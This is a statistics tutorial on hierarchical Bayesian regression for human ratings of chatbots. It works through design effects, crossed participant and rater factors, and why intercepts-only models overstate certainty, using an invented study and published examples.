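# Hierarchical Bayesian regression for human-rated AI evaluations with repeated participants and raters

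## What are repeated-measures ratings, and what is a hierarchical Bayesian regression?

Hierarchical Bayesian regression is a statistical method for data with several measurements from each person or thing. Ecologists fit such models to data on birds that breed year after year, and education researchers fit them to data on pupils who share a school. In the evaluation of conversational AI, the measurements are ratings. People talk with chatbots, other people score the conversations, and an analyst wants to know which chatbot did better and how confident to be in the answer.

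### How the ratings arise

A typical study compares two AI models or chatbots, called *systems*. A *participant* talks with each system, usually following a *scenario*, which is a task or role that the organisers assign to keep the conversations comparable. A *rater* later reads both transcripts and scores them. One rater's judgement of one pair of conversations is an *assessment*. In some studies, participants also rate the systems. Recruiting and training people costs money, so organisers usually want more than one contribution from each person. Because raters disagree, organisers also send each pair of conversations to several raters, as Google's LearnLM Team did when it evaluated an AI tutor in *LearnLM* (2024).

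Such a plan quickly produces repeated ratings. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), researchers recruited 124 raters to score 200 finished dialogues in which one person recommends films to another. Each dialogue received at least five ratings, for a total of 1,053 evaluations, or about eight and a half per rater.

An invented study makes the structure easier to see. Forty participants each hold one conversation with system A and one with system B, which gives 40 pairs. Three raters, out of a pool of 24, judge each pair and score both conversations on a seven-point scale, so each rater judges five pairs. The study therefore yields 120 assessments and 240 ratings. Every assessment gives a difference, the rating of B minus the rating of A, and the 120 differences average 0.33. System B comes out a third of a scale point ahead. Six of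 the 120 rows might look like this:

| Participant | Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P01 | R03 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| P01 | R11 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| P01 | R20 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| P02 | R03 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| P02 | R07 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| P02 | R16 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

Participant P01 has three rows because three raters read that person's conversations. Rater R03 rated both participants and gave both low scores, while the other raters gave mostly fives and sixes.

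### Repeated measures and grouping factors

Data are called *repeated measures* when one unit, such as a person, supplies more than one data point. Measurements from the same unit tend to resemble each other. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* (Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of chicks. Chicks from one clutch are likely to be more alike than chicks from different clutches, so an analyst who counts them as independent overstates how much evidence there is. Ratings show the same pattern. A participant who types vague one-line questions may get poor answers from both systems, and all three raters will read those answers. Raters also have their own habits. In *Emotion recognition and extraversion of medical students*, people acting as patients each rated only some of the medical students, and the researchers pointed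 out that a difference in scores might come from the raters' standards as easily as from the students' behaviour.

A variable that sorts the data into such clusters is a *grouping factor*. *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) uses this term for the lme4 software package. The *levels* of a grouping factor are the individual clusters. The invented study has two grouping factors: participant, with 40 levels, and rater, with 24.

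Two grouping factors can be nested or crossed. One is *nested* in the other when each of its levels belongs to only one level of the other. Harrison and colleagues describe a population of birds in five woodlands where females never move between woodlands, so females are nested within woodlands. If the researcher returns for five years, year is *crossed* with woodland, because every woodland appears in every year. In the invented study, conversations are nested in participants, because each conversation has only one participant. Raters and participants are crossed, because R03 rates conversations from both P01 and P02, and R03, R11 and R20 all rate conversations from P01.

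The crossing is far from complete, though, because only 120 of the 960 possible combinations of 24 raters and 40 participants occur. *Association between chronic diseases in childhood and subsequent educational achievement*, a Danish cohort study, had the same arrangement with pupils and schools. Pupils tested in several years could change schools, so they were not nested within schools, but no pupil attended every school, as complete crossing would require. The study's researchers call such factors *partially crossed*. Elsewhere the usual term is "cross-classified", as in *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments*, where each observation belongs to both a participant and a rater. With such data, no single way of sorting the rows into separate piles captures all the resemblance among them. Sorting by participant, for example, scatters R03's low scores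 over five piles.

### Regression, prior and posterior

A *regression* is an equation that predicts an outcome from other quantities and adds an error term for whatever the prediction misses. Alter, Too and Cribbie (2024), in *Navigating the Bayes maze*, a tutorial for psychologists, work through one with survey data from 340 American adults:

political knowledge = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × education + error

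The numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂ are *coefficients*, which the analyst estimates from the data. A conventional fit gives b₂ = 0.99, so if two people are the same age, the one with an extra year of education should score about one point higher.

The plainest regression for the invented study has a single predictor, which equals 0 for a rating of system A and 1 for a rating of system B:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × (system is B) + error

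Here b₀ is the average rating of A, and b₁ is how much higher B scores on average. The estimate of b₁ is 0.33, the same as the average of the differences. The equation has no terms for the person who held the conversation or the person who rated it, so any differences between people go into the error term. The usual way of fitting the equation assumes that the errors are independent.

What makes a regression *Bayesian* is the use of probability for the coefficients themselves. Before looking at the data, the analyst writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which values of a coefficient are credible and how credible each one is. The data enter through the *likelihood*, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the coefficient. Bayes's theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution of the coefficient after the data have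 had their say:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; a constant then scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. In their survey example, Alter and colleagues supposed that earlier research suggested an education coefficient of about 1.05, so they gave it a prior centred on that value with a standard deviation of 0.3. The posterior had a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its mean is close to 0.99, the estimate from the data alone, because the data from 340 respondents contained much more information than the prior. With few data, the prior would have had more influence on the posterior.

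A posterior gives the probability that a coefficient exceeds any chosen value. Alter and colleagues found a 98% probability that the education coefficient exceeded 0.8. For the invented study, the natural quantity to calculate is the probability that b₁ exceeds zero, meaning that people like these raters consider B the better system.

### Credible and confidence intervals

Analysts usually summarise a posterior with a *credible interval*, a range that has a stated probability of containing the unknown quantity, given the model, the prior and the data. The 95% credible interval for the education coefficient runs from 0.82 to 1.19, which Alter and colleagues interpret as a 95% chance that the coefficient lies between those two numbers.

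The more familiar *confidence interval* is written the same way but defined differently. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) uses the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, in which a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples, produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. The percentage describes the procedure. In this theory the true value is fixed and the interval varies from sample to sample, so any one computed interval either contains the true value or doesn't. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists the belief that a computed interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value among the most common misreadings of confidence intervals.

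An example from Morey and colleagues shows why the difference between confidence and credible intervals matters. A submersible 10 metres long has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly in the middle, and two bubbles rise from random points along its length. Suppose the rescuers take the midpoint between the bubbles and allow 1.46 metres on either side. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure, since over many such accidents half of the intervals would contain the hatch. Now suppose the bubbles appear at 0.5 and 9.5 metres. No bubble can rise more than 5 metres from the hatch, so the hatch must lie between 4.5 and 5.5 metres. The 50% confidence interval runs from 3.54 to 6.46 metres, so it is certain to contain the hatch. If all locations are treated as equally probable at the start, the 50% credible interval runs from 4.75 to 5.25 metres, and the hatch has a 50% chance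 of being inside it.

Morey and colleagues chose a case where the confidence and credible intervals have different end points. In an ordinary regression with a weak prior, the end points are often nearly the same, and only the interpretation differs. The credible interval is simpler to interpret, but it requires an extra assumption, the prior, which a critic may dispute.

### What "hierarchical" adds

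A hierarchical regression gives each participant and each rater their own term and treats those terms as draws from a common distribution, whose spread the model estimates along with its other parameters. Each person's estimate therefore depends partly on their own data and partly on everyone else's, which statisticians call *partial pooling*.

Bates and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sleep experiment. Eighteen people slept three hours a night, and researchers measured their reaction times each day, for a total of 180 measurements. The average person started at 251.4 milliseconds and slowed by 10.47 milliseconds per day. People differed in their starting point and rate of slowing, so the model lets both vary from person to person. A person's difference from the average starting point is a *varying intercept*, and their difference from the average rate of slowing is a *varying slope*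 (many textbooks write "random" for "varying"). The estimated spread of either one across people is a *group-level standard deviation*, which was 24.74 milliseconds for the intercepts and 5.92 milliseconds per day for the slopes. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people would slow by between 4.5 and 16.4 milliseconds a day.

The same two terms apply to ratings, with the change from system A to system B replacing the passing days. A rater's varying intercept is how far that rater scores all systems above or below the average, and R03 has a low one. The varying slope is how far the rater's preference between A and B differs from the average preference. Two raters can be equally strict but prefer different systems.

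A model can be hierarchical without being Bayesian. The lme4 software uses no priors and finds the single set of values that best fits the data, using maximum likelihood or a variant of it. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell human from AI-generated online discussions, up to six times each. The study used lme4 to fit a model with a varying intercept for each participant, since some people are better at the task. The Bayesian version puts a prior on every unknown, including the group-level standard deviations, and returns a posterior for each. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposed this version as a general framework for AI evaluation statistics, because advanced evaluations often have a nested structure and testing the most advanced systems is expensive.

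### The variances in the invented study

How much the repetition matters depends on how much the people in a study differ, so the invented study also needs variances to describe those differences. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, measured in scale points.

The difference B − A within a single assessment has a variance of 2.5, which comes from three sources. Participants contribute 0.5. Part of this is preference in a loose sense, because one person's way of conversing suits system B better than another's does, and part is luck, because either system may have done unusually well or badly in that one conversation. These two parts cannot be separated here, since each participant talks to each system only once. Raters contribute 0.4, because some of them like B's manner more than others do. The remaining 1.6 is specific to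 the single assessment and reflects how this rater happened to react to this pair, inattentive reading, and the rounding of an impression to a whole number. The standard deviation of a single difference is therefore about 1.6 scale points, almost five times the mean difference of 0.33.

Ratings also vary in their overall level. The intercepts have a variance of 0.3 between participants and 0.6 between raters, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.55 and 0.77 points. R03's strictness is part of this variation. It lowers the scores of A and B equally, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

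Fixing these variances in advance keeps the arithmetic simple enough to check by hand. In a real study they are unknown, so the regression has to estimate them from the ratings, and those estimates are uncertain.

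## Why does treating every rating as independent overstate certainty, and when does it not?

System B leads the invented study by an average of 0.33 scale points. The *standard error* of that average measures how much it varies by chance. It is the standard deviation the average would show if the organisers repeated the whole study many times with new people. An average of N independent numbers, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/N, so an analyst who treats the 120 differences as independent gets a standard error of √(2.5/120) = 0.144. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.05 to 0.61, so B appears to be the better system.

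But the 120 differences come from only 40 participants and 24 raters. Treating them all as independent evidence is called *pseudoreplication*. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, cites warnings against it from several fields, including survey sampling and language model evaluation.

### Ratings that share one group

Take a single rater who judges m pairs of conversations. Each difference has variance σ², and any two of this rater's differences have a correlation of ρ, because the same personal preference went into both. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its terms plus a covariance for each term with each other term. That makes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

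variance of the sum = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

Dividing the sum by m gives the mean, and divides the variance by m²:

variance of the mean = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If k raters each judge m pairs, and differences from separate raters are independent, the average over all N = km differences has a variance k times smaller:

variance of the overall mean = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor σ²/N is the variance for independent ratings. The bracket is the *design effect*, which *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) defines as the actual sampling variance divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. Those surveys had the same problem as ratings, because organisers saved on travel by interviewing several people in one area, and people in one area tend to be alike.

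The correlation ρ is the *intraclass correlation*. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, a methods paper for neuroscientists, calculate it as a share of variance:

intraclass correlation = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Two ratings from the same group have only the group's own term in common, so their covariance is the variance of that term. Dividing it by the total variance gives their correlation, which is therefore the group's share of the variance. In the invented study, the B − A differences have an intraclass correlation of 0.4/2.5 = 0.16 within raters and 0.5/2.5 = 0.20 within participants.

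When ρ = 0, the design effect is 1 and the ratings are as informative as independent ones. The design effect rises to m when ρ = 1, so a rater's five judgements give only as much information as one. The *effective sample size of the ratings* is the number of ratings divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent ratings that would give the same precision.

Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. In an example from Kish and colleagues, groups of 50 with an intraclass correlation of 0.10 have a design effect of 5.9, and a correlation of 0.01 still gives 1.49. A published intraclass correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many ratings each person gave. For planning a new study, Kish and colleagues recommend reusing the correlation from an earlier study and recomputing the design effect for the new group size. An organiser who wants to use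 experienced raters but give each of them more conversations can do the same.

### Participants and raters at once

The formula above allows for one grouping factor, and the invented study has two that cross. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out the variance for this arrangement with data such as film ratings in mind, where customers and films play the parts of raters and participants. Each observation is the sum of an overall average, a term for its row, a term for its column and an error. A participant with n of the N differences has a weight of n/N in the average, and so adds (n/N)² times the participant variance to the variance of that average. Raters contribute in the same way. Adding everything up gives

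variance of the mean = (ν_P × σ_P² + ν_R × σ_R² + σ_E²) / N

Here σ_P², σ_R² and σ_E² are the variances for participants, raters and error. The multiplier ν_P is the sum of the squared numbers of differences per participant, divided by N, and ν_R is the same for raters. When everyone in a group has the same number of differences, ν equals that number, so ν_P = 3 and ν_R = 5. For the invented data the formula then reduces to dividing each variance by the number of separate draws behind it:

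0.5/40 + 0.4/24 + 1.6/120 = 0.0125 + 0.0167 + 0.0133 = 0.0425

The standard error is √0.0425 = 0.206, and the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.73. The interval now includes zero, so it is unclear from this study which system people like these prefer. Participants have a larger variance than raters, but raters make the largest of the three contributions because there are only 24 of them.

The intraclass correlations give a design effect of 1 + (2 × 0.20) + (4 × 0.16) = 2.04, so the 120 differences carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. If the two systems were equally good, an analyst using the standard error of 0.144 would declare a winner about 17% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

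Accounting for only participants or only raters corrects just part of the overstated certainty. The standard error is 0.171 with participants alone and 0.185 with raters alone.

Collecting more ratings from the same people makes the mistake worse. Suppose all 24 raters judged all 40 pairs, giving 960 differences. The formula that assumes independence would give a standard error of 0.051, but the correct value would be 0.176. This is only a little below the 0.206 with 120 differences, because the study would still have the same 40 participants and 24 raters.

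Uneven workloads also reduce precision. If half of the raters judged two pairs each and the other half judged eight, the average would still be five, but ν_R would rise to 6.8 and the standard error to 0.220. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) derives the same correction for a single grouping factor, with a weighted average group size in place of the plain average. Online data can be far more uneven. Owen calculated ν for a Netflix data set of more than 100 million film ratings and got about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. Considering only the variation between films, an average of those ratings is about as precise as an average over 1,800 equally popular films.

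Owen's derivation requires the terms to be independent of one another, but they don't have to follow a bell curve. A study with many scenarios might need a third term, and *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the calculation to more than two factors.

The sum includes a rater term because the 24 raters are treated as a sample from a larger population. Didenko and colleagues cite a result by Abadie and colleagues that whether such an adjustment is needed depends on how researchers sampled and assigned their units, and that correlation within groups is not enough to justify it. An organisation might care only about its own 24 raters, perhaps because they are its entire expert panel. Their preferences are then part of what it wants to measure, so the rater term drops out and the variance falls to 0.5/40 + 1.6/120 = 0.0258. The interval becomes 0.01 to 0.65, which barely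 excludes zero. Aarts and colleagues note that treating groups as fixed in this way limits the conclusion to those groups.

### When leniency cancels out

So far the people in the study have differed in which system they prefer. Suppose instead that they all have the same preference and differ only in leniency, with variances of 0.3 for participants and 0.6 for raters. Each of the two ratings in a difference contributes 0.8 to the remaining variance of 1.6, so a single rating has a variance of 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.7.

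Leniency cancels in the subtraction, as R03's strictness did, so the differences are independent and have a standard error of √(1.6/120) = 0.115.

Now suppose an analyst ignores who rated what and compares 120 ratings of A with 120 ratings of B as if they came from unrelated people. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.7/120 + 1.7/120) = 0.168, which still includes the variation in leniency that the study design removed from the comparison. The resulting interval runs from 0.00 to 0.66, while the correct one runs from 0.10 to 0.56, so ignoring the groups makes the analyst less certain than the data warrant.

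Medical statisticians know this reversal from trials that run in several hospitals, where patients at one hospital resemble each other. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, cover both directions with one formula:

design effect = 1 + (S − 1)ρ

S measures how unevenly the two treatments are spread over the hospitals. If every hospital gives each treatment to half of its patients, S is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ρ, which is below 1. If every hospital uses only one treatment, S is roughly the number of patients per hospital, and the formula reduces to Kish's. In Vierron and Giraudeau's example of ten hypothetical hospitals with an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 0.91 when the hospitals use the treatments in similar proportions, 1.48 when the proportions vary a lot, and 4.28 when each hospital uses only one treatment.

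In rating data, raters correspond to hospitals and systems to treatments. If each rater sees conversations from only one system, differences in rater leniency no longer cancel, and strict raters who happen to be assigned to system A will make system B look better by comparison. In the leniency example, the two ratings in an assessment have a correlation of 0.9/1.7 = 0.53, so the design effect is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. Multiplying the unpaired variance by 0.47 gives the correct variance.

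An unpaired analysis loses more precision as that correlation rises. According to *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome*, ignoring which hospital each patient attended multiplies the standard error of a treatment effect by 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. In a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a correlation of 0.01 would lower that chance by only 0.4 percentage points, while correlations of 0.10 and 0.25 would lower it by 4.3 and 12.1 points.

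### Which results come out too certain

The formula from Vierron and Giraudeau assumes that a treatment works equally well in every hospital. For ratings, this becomes the strong assumption that everyone has the same preference between the systems. Aarts and colleagues simulated what happens when this assumption fails. For each of many settings, they generated 10,000 data sets with both experimental conditions in every group and counted how often common analyses found an effect.

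When groups differed only in their overall level, ignoring them never produced too many false positives, but it reduced power, the chance of detecting a real effect. With ten groups, five observations per condition in each group, a small effect and an intraclass correlation of 0.50, a plain t test on the individual observations had about 25% less power than an analysis that modelled the groups.

When the size of the effect itself varied between groups, ignoring that variation produced too many false positives instead. The researchers set the average effect to zero, so every positive finding was false. The false positive rate could reach 20% to 50%, depending on the settings, against an intended 5%. A variance of just 0.025 in the effect, half the value the researchers' guidelines define as small, could raise the rate to about 20%. More observations per group raised it further, for the same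 reason that 960 differences would be more misleading than 120.

In these simulations, when raters differed greatly in overall level and the effect also varied between them, the plain t test had a false positive rate of about 35%, and a hierarchical model with only varying intercepts had a rate of about 50%. Such a model removes leniency from the error term, which shrinks the standard error, but has no term for varying preferences to widen it again. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 participants each rated about 17 AI-generated case descriptions, and the researchers left out varying slopes because each participant saw few descriptions of each kind. They called the simpler model "more conservative", but it was less cautious if participants differed in which kind they preferred. Their main comparisons were more than 16 standard errors from zero,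 though, so they would hold even if the standard error were several times larger.

Leniency can cancel out when one system's score is subtracted from another's, but it remains in the average score of a single system. In the version of the study where people differ only in leniency, the mean rating of B has a standard error of √(0.3/40 + 0.6/24 + 0.8/120) = 0.198. Treating the ratings as independent gives √(1.7/120) = 0.119. Treating the same 240 ratings as independent can therefore understate the uncertainty in each system's score and overstate the uncertainty in the difference between them.

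The table lists the possibilities for the invented study. In the unpaired rows, the analyst treats the ratings of A and B as two separate samples. In the paired rows, the analyst first takes the difference between the two ratings within each assessment.

| Quantity | How people differ | Standard error, ignoring groups | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of one system | Leniency | 0.119 | 0.198 |
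| B − A, paired | Leniency and preference | 0.144 | 0.206 |
| B − A, unpaired | Leniency and preference | 0.179 | 0.206 |
| B − A, paired | Leniency | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| B − A, unpaired | Leniency | 0.168 | 0.115 |

Ignoring groups thus overstates certainty about a single system's mean, and about the difference between two systems when people vary in which they prefer. In the third row, however, the analyst makes two mistakes that partly offset each other. Failing to cancel out leniency makes the standard error larger, and ignoring that each person's preferences repeat across their ratings makes it smaller. With more variation in leniency, the unpaired standard error could have been too large.

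The first kind of overstatement can be large in real AI evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for the scores of Anthropic's models on three tests, calculated first as if all questions were independent and then as *clustered standard errors*, which allow for correlation within groups. The groups are sets of related questions, not people. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The clustered standard error was larger by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, 1.88 on MGSM and 1.10 on RACE-H.

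Those ratios are consistent with the design effect formula. MGSM has 250 problems in ten versions each, so a ratio of 1.88, which squares to a design effect of about 3.5, implies an intraclass correlation near 0.28. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, against about 16 for DROP, so the same correlation would inflate its standard error less. Miller's figures date from November 2024, and newer models fail on different questions and may well give different ratios. The figures also don't measure how similar one human rater's ratings are to each other.

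### How much raters of AI output differ

Published estimates of the variance between people who judge AI output range from almost zero to substantial. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), in which human raters scored code written by language models according to fixed criteria, reports an estimate near the low end. The variance between raters was 0.0014 and the error variance was 2.8027, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.0005. At that correlation, a rater would have to give roughly a thousand scores before the design effect reached 1.5. The small variance between raters shows that they were equally strict on average, but they could still have disagreed about individual programs, and that disagreement would be part of the large error variance. The estimate therefore doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that their raters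 were highly consistent.

Rating a conversation leaves more room for personal standards than grading code with a marking scheme. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people to talk with four language models in each of four kinds of conversation and to rate every conversation from 0 to 100, for 16 ratings per person. For how much people liked the conversation, the variance between participants was 144 and the residual variance was 476, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.23. The correlation was 0.27 for how engaging the conversation was and 0.36 for how personalised the model seemed. At 0.23, the design effect for the average of all ratings is about 4.5, so 8,460 ratings estimate the average liking rating about as precisely as 1,900 independent ones.

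Comparisons between the models are much more precise because every participant rated all four. The reported standard errors for differences in liking are about 0.68 points. An unpaired calculation from the same variances gives about 0.77, so ignoring which ratings came from the same participant would have lost precision here too.

It is less clear whether 0.68 is itself large enough. Kirk and colleagues used a varying intercept for each participant but no varying slopes, so they calculated their standard errors as if nobody had a lasting personal preference among the models. That assumption is doubtful in a study of personalisation. Research on other kinds of judgement also suggests that people differ in more than leniency. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), where experts rated scientific papers, differences between judges accounted for more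 of the variance than differences between papers. Part of the variance between judges came from their responding differently to the same characteristics of a paper. When the researchers randomly shuffled those characteristics among the papers, that part almost vanished, as expected if the differences in response are real.

In the closest comparison in *PRISM-X*, a model tuned to each participant's own earlier ratings beat a model tuned to everyone's pooled ratings by 1.46 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 2.78. Each participant contributed four such differences, one per kind of conversation. If the four had an intraclass correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 1.3, and the interval would widen to −0.05 to 2.97, which includes zero. The personalised model also led the model without this tuning by 5.78 points, and the interval for that lead would stay well above zero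 after the same correction.

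## How is the regression written, and which grouping factors belong in it?

The personalised model's lead in *PRISM-X* was in doubt because the regression lacked a term. Writing such a regression involves choosing which grouping factors get their own terms, and whether each gets an intercept, a slope or both. The equation for the invented study is easiest to follow one term at a time.

Let x be −½ for a rating of system A and +½ for a rating of system B. Then b₁ is still B's average lead over A, and b₀ is the average rating across both systems:

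rating = b₀ + b₁x + e

`rating ~ 1 + x`

The second line is the same equation in the notation that lme4 shares with brms, an R package for Bayesian regression. The 1 stands for the average, and the software adds the residual e automatically.

### Intercepts for people and scenarios

Some participants hold conversations that go well with any system, so each participant gets an intercept, P₀:

rating = b₀ + b₁x + P₀ + e

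`rating ~ 1 + x + (1 | participant)`

A rating equals the average, plus or minus half the system effect, plus how far this participant's conversations lie above or below the average, plus whatever is left over. The bracket in the formula gives each participant an intercept, and the 40 intercepts follow a bell curve centred on zero.

Raters get an intercept for leniency, R₀, and scenarios get one for how easy they are, S₀:

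rating = b₀ + b₁x + P₀ + R₀ + S₀ + e

`rating ~ 1 + x + (1 | participant) + (1 | rater) + (1 | scenario)`

Suppose the average is 4.6, rater R03's intercept is −1.3 and participant P01's is 0.1. System B adds half of 0.33, or about 0.17. The equation predicts 4.6 + 0.17 + 0.1 − 1.3 = 3.57 for R03's rating of P01's conversation with B. R03 gave a 4, so the residual is 0.43.

The scenario term matters in a study like *LearnLM*, which had 49 scenarios, some with a cooperative pupil and others with a pupil who kept changing the subject. The invented study has no variance between scenarios, so the regression omits S₀ from here on.

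### Slopes for preferences

So far the equation gives everybody the same preference for B, 0.33 points. Slopes remove that restriction:

rating = b₀ + P₀ + R₀ + (b₁ + P₁ + R₁)x + e

`rating ~ 1 + x + (1 + x | participant) + (1 + x | rater)`

The bracketed coefficient of x is B's lead over A when a given rater scores a given participant's conversations. R03 scored B one point higher than A for P01 and two points higher for P02, so R03's slope R₁ is probably positive, though two participants provide little evidence.

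The model also estimates the correlation between intercepts and slopes. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised language models affect people over repeated sessions, gave each participant an intercept and, where the fit succeeded, a slope for session. For feelings of closeness, the intercept variance was 4.77, the slope variance was 0.12, and the covariance was −0.14, which gives a correlation of about −0.19. People with higher intercepts therefore tended to have slightly lower slopes.

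Each additional system adds another slope per rater, so with eight systems, `(1 + system | rater)` requires 8 variances and 28 correlations for the raters alone. A simpler version is `(1 | rater) + (1 | rater:system)`, which gives each rater a separate deviation for each system and assumes that all of these deviations have the same variance.

### A term for the conversation

If a system gives an unusually good answer, all three raters of that conversation see it. A conversation term, C, captures what the ratings of one conversation have in common beyond the participant's usual level and preference:

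rating = b₀ + P₀ + R₀ + (b₁ + P₁ + R₁)x + C + e

`rating ~ 1 + x + (1 + x | participant) + (1 + x | rater) + (1 | conversation)`

This version works only if participants talk with each system more than once, as they did for *LearnLM*. In the invented study, P₁ and C describe the same variation, so the analyst has to include only one. Including either gives a standard error of 0.206, while leaving out both gives 0.185.

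A model can separate a cluster's effect from residual error only if the cluster has more than one observation (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013, *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*). *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of multilingual language models, had only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language. It therefore omitted a term for each combination, because the model could not have separated that term from residual error.

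When a conversation is rated at several turns, the regression can include a slope over turns for each conversation as well as an intercept. In *Don't Ask* (2026), language models rated themselves on a numeric scale at successive turns, and the regression included both terms for each conversation and an intercept for each topic.

The two ratings in a single assessment may also share an influence, such as the rater's mood that morning, which the term `(1 | rater:participant)` would capture. Omitting this term makes a comparison of systems too cautious, because the shared part cancels in the difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for benchmarks where every model answers the same questions. Intercepts for 14 broad question categories did little to reduce the standard error of a difference between models,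 and pairing the answers properly required an intercept for each question. According to the paper, the regression probably lacks the term that pairs the observations if the standard error is close to that of an unpaired comparison even though the group-level variance is sizeable.

### Why intercepts alone do not protect a comparison

Many analysts include only intercepts for people and test items. Barr and colleagues reviewed 20 psycholinguistics articles that used hierarchical models and found that six included only intercepts and another six didn't report which terms they used. They call it a common misconception that intercepts for people and items are enough to make the remaining errors independent.

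For scores of single conversations, this is the most serious mistake an analyst can make with these models. Take a rater whose preference for B is one point stronger than average. That rater scores B half a point higher and A half a point lower than the intercepts predict. An intercepts-only model has nowhere to put those half points except the residual. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so preferences add 0.5/4 = 0.125 for participants and 0.4/4 = 0.1 for raters to the residual variance of 0.8, making 1.025. The model treats all of this as independent noise, so the standard error comes out near

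√(1.025/120 + 1.025/120) = 0.131

The resulting interval, 0.07 to 0.59, excludes zero, which suggests B is clearly better. With the correct standard error of 0.206, the interval includes zero. If the systems were equally good, the interval from the intercepts-only model would still exclude zero about 21% of the time.

| Terms in the regression for single ratings | Standard error of B − A |
|---|---|
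| No terms for people | 0.179 |
| Intercepts for participants and raters | 0.131 |
| Both intercepts, slopes for participants only | 0.171 |
| Both intercepts, slopes for raters only | 0.185 |
| Both intercepts and both slopes | 0.206 |

The intercepts-only model is the worst in the table, further from 0.206 than a regression with no terms for people at all.

Barr and colleagues found the same pattern as Aarts and colleagues. They simulated experiments in which 24 people responded to 12 or 24 test items under two conditions, with no true average difference between them. When every item appeared in both conditions, an intercepts-only model found a difference in 44% of the experiments with 12 items and 50% of those with 24. The model with all intercepts and slopes did so about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. A model with the slopes but not the intercepts also stayed near 6%, so the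 slopes limit false positives and the intercepts mainly add precision. Intercepts-only models still had false positive rates of 42% and 48% when the researchers tested them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the kind of sampling that Bayesian software uses.

Whether an analysis allows for raters disagreeing about models can change its conclusions. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked three raters to score how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences. Every rater scored every model on every sentence. The raters' averages ran from 2.86 to 4.35 on a five-point scale, which rater intercepts would absorb, but the raters also disagreed about which models were better. The usual test, which ignores that disagreement, gave significant differences for 19 of the 28 pairs of models, while a test that took the rater as the unit of replication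 gave none.

The overall test changed just as much. Its F statistic compares the variation between models with the variation expected by chance, so a value near 1 gives no sign of a difference. F was 18.62 when the residual was used to estimate chance variation and 0.59 when the raters' disagreement was used instead. Three raters are too few to rank the eight models or to show that they are equally good.

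Omitting a random slope can matter little when the effect is very large. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, used four language models as raters and collected 580,608 scores of treatment advice for 16 synthetic patients. Advice written with the help of reference documents scored 13.60 points higher on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 13.50 to 13.71. The regressions had random effects only for patient, prompt order and run, so they assumed that the documents helped equally with every patient. If that benefit varied between patients with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the standard error of the average benefit would be at least 2/√16 = 0.5, and the interval would be almost ten times as wide. It would still be far from zero. If the 1.17-point difference between moderate and lenient scoring instructions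 varied as much, its interval would barely exclude zero.

### Comparative ratings

Subtracting the equation for A from the equation for B cancels P₀ and R₀:

difference = b₁ + P₁ + R₁ + e′

`difference ~ 1 + (1 | participant) + (1 | rater)`

Here e′ is the difference between the two residuals and has a variance of 1.6. The average of the new outcome is B's lead, and the old slopes have become intercepts. A rater's intercept is now that rater's preference, so a model with intercepts alone gives the correct standard error, 0.206.

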